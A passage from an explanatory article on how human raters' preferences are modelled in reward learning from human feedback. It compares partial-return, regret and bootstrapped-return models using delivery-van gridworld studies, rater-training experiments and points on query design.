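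Partial return lost by a wide margin, largely because of the queries. In every first-round pair, both segments had the same number of moves before any ending, so the answers gave no information about the constant. The learned reward could easily give the van an incentive to keep driving forever.

Knox and colleagues added a second round specifically to help partial return. Some new pairs compared a segment that ended the run with one that didn't. Others showed the same ending reached after different numbers of moves. If one van arrives after one move and another after three, adding $c$ to the reward for every move changes their partial returns by different amounts, so the constant no longer cancels. This works only if the developer also assumes that the reward is zero after the run ends.

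With both rounds combined, partial return also learned near-optimal driving whenever it had about 180 answers or more. With smaller samples, regret still learned it more often. When the team removed only the pairs with early endings, partial return fell back to −12.7.

A set of queries can therefore be excellent for finding out how raters choose and still be very poor for training one of the candidate models. The poor score in the first round was not evidence about the raters. A team that stopped after that round could have reported the right winner partly for the wrong reason and greatly exaggerated how much the choice of family matters in practice.

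### Decisions or outcomes?

The original experiment also left open whether people judge decisions. Nothing in the delivery game depends on chance, so good decisions always lead to good positions. Raters who valued only the money earned and the van's new prospects would have given the same answers as raters who assessed each decision.

Gambles can separate these explanations. Suppose an action has an even chance of winning 11 dollars or losing 10, and the alternative pays nothing. Taking the gamble is the better decision. If raters compare a segment where the gamble wins with one where it loses, the regret model predicts an even split because the decision was the same in both. Raters who care about outcomes will prefer the win.

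Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added chance to the game, with tunnels that send the van to a random exit. In a control group of ten people, a rule based on the change in expected reward predicted 67.8% of answers and one based on regret predicted 65.9%, a difference much too small to decide between them.

Critics have also questioned the regret model's assumption about what raters know. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) imagine someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on its right but wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right. This person prefers to see the robot go left. An agent that knows the grid's true layout, and assumes the person does too, will infer that something valuable is on the left.

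They propose a third family, bootstrapped return, in which raters add their own estimate of future reward, right or wrong, to the partial return. The developer fits that estimate along with the reward, so a false belief about the grid doesn't have to distort what the agent learns about the goal. If the estimates are correct and nothing depends on chance, this family makes the same predictions as regret for any two segments with the same start, so only pairs with different starts can separate the two families. In the three-weight model, regret gives the start a weight of −1 and bootstrapped return gives it 0, so the fitted −0.53 lies about halfway between them.

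Raters may also consider how capable the agent is. A short route along a cliff is a good choice for an expert driver but a bad one for a clumsy driver. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed some participants a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well and others a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared faster driving with more cautious driving. Those who saw the crash video leaned more towards caution than those who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The team also kept only 146 of 259 participants and used only answers given with extreme confidence. Even so, it would be wise to tell all raters the same thing about the agent before testing reward-model families.

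*SP3O* (2026) falls between partial return and regret. It assumes that raters can foresee how the current agent will continue, but not that they know the best possible behaviour.

There is little independent evidence on the original question. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot segments with the total reward displayed above each one. In one kind of comparison, most preferred the segment with less reward, apparently because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This fits the case against partial return, but five people are too few to show much, and disliking clumsy movement may not be the same as judging regret.

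### Teaching raters to follow a family

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make raters fit the model. They showed some people each segment's partial return or regret and trained others to calculate one of these quantities. For a third group, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

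The table shows how often the target family predicted raters' choices in the game without chance, with and without the influence.

| Influence | Target | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Train raters | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Train raters | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
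| Train raters, then test in a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Train raters, then test in a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Change the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Change the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four experiments, regret predicted the control group better than partial return did. This is the best replication so far of the original result, although it comes from largely the same team. Raters moved easily towards partial return but had less room to move towards regret. Training in regret didn't carry over to the new game, perhaps because it was tiring. People in that group found it harder to focus and rated themselves worse at the calculation.

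The groups had only nine or ten people each, except when the team displayed the quantities. In the main training experiment, the filters removed one of the 11 people trained in regret, but nine of the 19 in each of the other two groups. The training may have helped people understand the game, or the people left in each group may have differed in other ways.

Raters didn't necessarily agree with the rule they followed. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained in partial return rated their agreement 4.2 on average, and those trained in regret rated theirs 6.3. A developer should therefore compare families using untrained raters and a neutral question, and consider training raters only later, when collecting data for the reward model.

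A small change of wording can have unexpected effects. In the game with tunnels, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to expected outcomes, but the answers shifted significantly towards regret.

It also isn't enough for raters to follow the assumed family. Raters trained in partial return followed it well, but the partial-return model often learned a poor reward from their answers. The queries again contained too few early endings of the right kind. Adding 50 simulated answers on pairs with such endings improved the results.

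### What adaptive selection and repeats could have added

Adaptive selection would have made little difference to the overall conclusion. Each family had only one unknown scale factor, so the team could find informative pairs in advance, and it collected more than enough answers to tell the two families apart.

Better selection could have helped classify individual raters. Each gave about 36 answers, which at the study's average rate would give odds of only about 5 to 1 for one family over the other. Pairs with equal partial returns and a regret difference of 4 would be much more informative. Partial return predicts that raters choose the lower-regret option 50% of the time, whatever its scale factor. Regret predicts 77% if each dollar of regret adds 0.3 to the log-odds, which is close to the fitted weights. If a rater follows regret, reaching odds of 19 to 1 would then take about 19 answers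 on average. Most raters could have answered enough of these pairs within the same session, with some time left for repeats.

That would help explain the half-weight on the starting position. Perhaps every rater partly ignores where the van began, or perhaps some ignore it completely and others don't. These possibilities call for different reward models, but we can't tell from the pooled weights which is right.

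Adaptive selection would not have prevented the failure in the first round, because a rule that scores pairs by what they reveal about the family does not score them on whether they help determine the missing constant. D-optimal design, with the reward treated as unknown, would have shown that the constant was unresolved. But it could have fixed the problem only if the candidates included early endings, and none did in the first round.

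Asking raters the same question more than once would have shown how close the best loss, 0.548, is to the lowest achievable. The study collected about 1.5 answers per pair, mostly from different people, which is too few to measure how consistent each rater was. If raters agreed with themselves 68% of the time, like the ChatGPT users described earlier, and every pair was equally noisy, no model could get a loss below about 0.50. The three-weight model would then have captured most of what could be predicted. If they agreed with themselves 94% of the time, like the scientists, the limit would be about 0.14, and all the models in the study would be missing most of what drives people's choices.
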